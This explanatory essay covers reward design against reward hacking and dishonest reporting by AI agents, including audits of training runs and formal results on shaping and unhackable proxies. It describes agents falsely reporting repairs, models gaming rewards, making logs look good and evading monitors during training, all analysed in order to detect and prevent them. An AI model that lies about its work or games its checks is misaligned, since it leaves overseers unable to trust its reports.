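Once a scheme is in use, the designer should keep comparing a random sample of reports with logs or repeat measurements. Checking only suspicious reports would miss convincing lies. A small random sample can also miss rare lies, so even if 100 sampled reports all turn out to be true, as many as 3 per cent of all reports could still be false.

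*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends saving every run in full, with a separate score for each part of the reward. A total score can't reveal cheating because it rises when the model cheats successfully. The full record also lets a developer use old runs to answer new questions.

Developers can use the same records to look for problems during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 10,000 to 100,000 runs every one to three days. If many runs had exactly the same score, the model had usually found one fixed answer that always earned it. The audits also included reconstructing the model's submissions from the three best runs on each type of task and checking what each submission did.

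It also helps to know when cheating began. Comparing a model before and after training can show that it learned to cheat, but *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the cheating may have started long before it became obvious. An AI agent narrowed down when it started by examining versions of the model saved during training. The agent succeeded mostly with shortcuts that left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates, so subtler cheating may be harder to date.

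If a developer penalizes the model for whatever the log review catches, the model may learn to make its logs look good, which would make the review unreliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites two studies in which models evaded monitors during training.

### What formal tools add

A designer can use formal results to answer some of these questions for every policy at once, including policies they haven't thought of. However, each result covers only part of the problem.

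**Potential-based shaping.** Knox and colleagues describe a car that drives in circles, collecting a reward for progress on every lap without ever reaching its goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add hints without creating such loopholes. The designer assigns each situation a number, called its *potential*, and rewards each step with the potential after it minus the potential before it, so a car that returns to its starting point gains nothing from these hints. If later rewards count for less, the designer must discount the later potential too.

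A designer could use a potential to encourage an agent to read files. If the potential is 0.01 for each different file opened, the agent earns 0.01 for opening a new file and nothing for reopening an old one. The potential returns to zero when the run ends, so the agent loses everything it earned for opening files. It gets earlier feedback, but the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, leaves the best policy unchanged for every task.

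This guarantee also preserves the original reward's faults. If lying earned 0.1 more than admitting failure before, it still does. The practical benefits may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that these hints barely sped up a humanoid robot's learning, although their exact size mattered less than that of ordinary hints.

**Unhackable rewards.** Skalse and colleagues compare the reward a system is trained on, the *proxy*, with the *true reward* its designer cares about. The pair is *hackable* if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For example, suppose a household robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. A reward for each of the first two rooms it cleans is unhackable, because scoring higher never means cleaning fewer rooms. A reward for cleaning only the first room is hackable, because cleaning that room alone scores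 higher than cleaning the other two.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy score never lowers the true reward. It proves that if a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or scores them all the same. This is a very strict standard. Suppose a company values a repair at 10, an admitted failure at 4 and a false report at 0. It catches every false report, and pays 1 for a repair and 0 for anything else, so it never pays more for a worse outcome. But an agent that repairs one fault in ten and lies about the rest earns an average of 0.1 per fault, while an agent that always admits failure earns 0. The company values the first agent's work at an average of 1 per fault and the second's at 4.

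Scores of 1 for a repair, 0.4 for an admission and 0 for a false report would solve this, because they would be in proportion to the company's values. Under both the scores and those values, an admission would be worth the same as a 40 per cent chance of a repair and a 60 per cent chance of a false report, so their indifference points would match. An unhackable reward needs this agreement in every case, and the indifference-point check tests for it in a few.

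Skalse and colleagues show that with a finite number of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a hackable reward may cause no trouble if training never finds the policies that exploit it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. Hacking occurs when the proxy agrees reasonably well with the true reward for the system's behaviour before training, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than at the start. This definition is easier to apply but can miss new faults. The drawer-opening robot succeeded more often after training, so if success is the true reward, opening the wrong drawers doesn't count as hacking.

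**Causal influence diagrams.** In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw arrows between a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the system's reward. The system can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to the reward. In one example, software that recommends posts earns a reward for clicks. It can earn more by changing users' opinions, because opinions affect clicks. If it were rewarded instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, that path would disappear.

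The repair agent's report can affect its score by changing the grader's impression of the work. A designer could prevent this by basing the score on tests that don't use the report. OpenAI's confession training prevents a similar effect by scoring confessions separately.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. The diagram for the repair agent looks the same whether an admission scores −0.5 or −0.2, although the agent does better by lying in only one of those cases. The designer must also know which arrows to draw. If nobody realizes that the agent can edit its own log, the diagram will leave that path out.

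### Grader errors and unwritten payoffs

The formal tools analyse the reward that the designer writes down, which may differ from what reporters receive. For instance, the grader might mistake some true reports of success for lies. If a caught lie scores −2, each such mistake lowers an honest agent's reward by 3 points. If the grader rejects more than about 8 per cent of real repairs, the agent in the example does better by admitting failure without working. A designer can measure how often the grader rejects good repairs and accepts bad ones by testing it on repairs whose quality is already known.

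Payoffs outside the scheme are harder to find. If the company releases whichever version of the agent reports the most successes, a version that admits its failures is at a disadvantage regardless of its training scores. An extra benefit worth 0.7 points for each accepted report of success would make lying the better option again if admitting failure scores −0.2, and a benefit worth just over 2 points would do the same if a caught lie scores −2. The written scores don't include these benefits, so the designer has to ask what else depends on the reports, including who gets promoted, which contracts a firm keeps and which model a developer releases.
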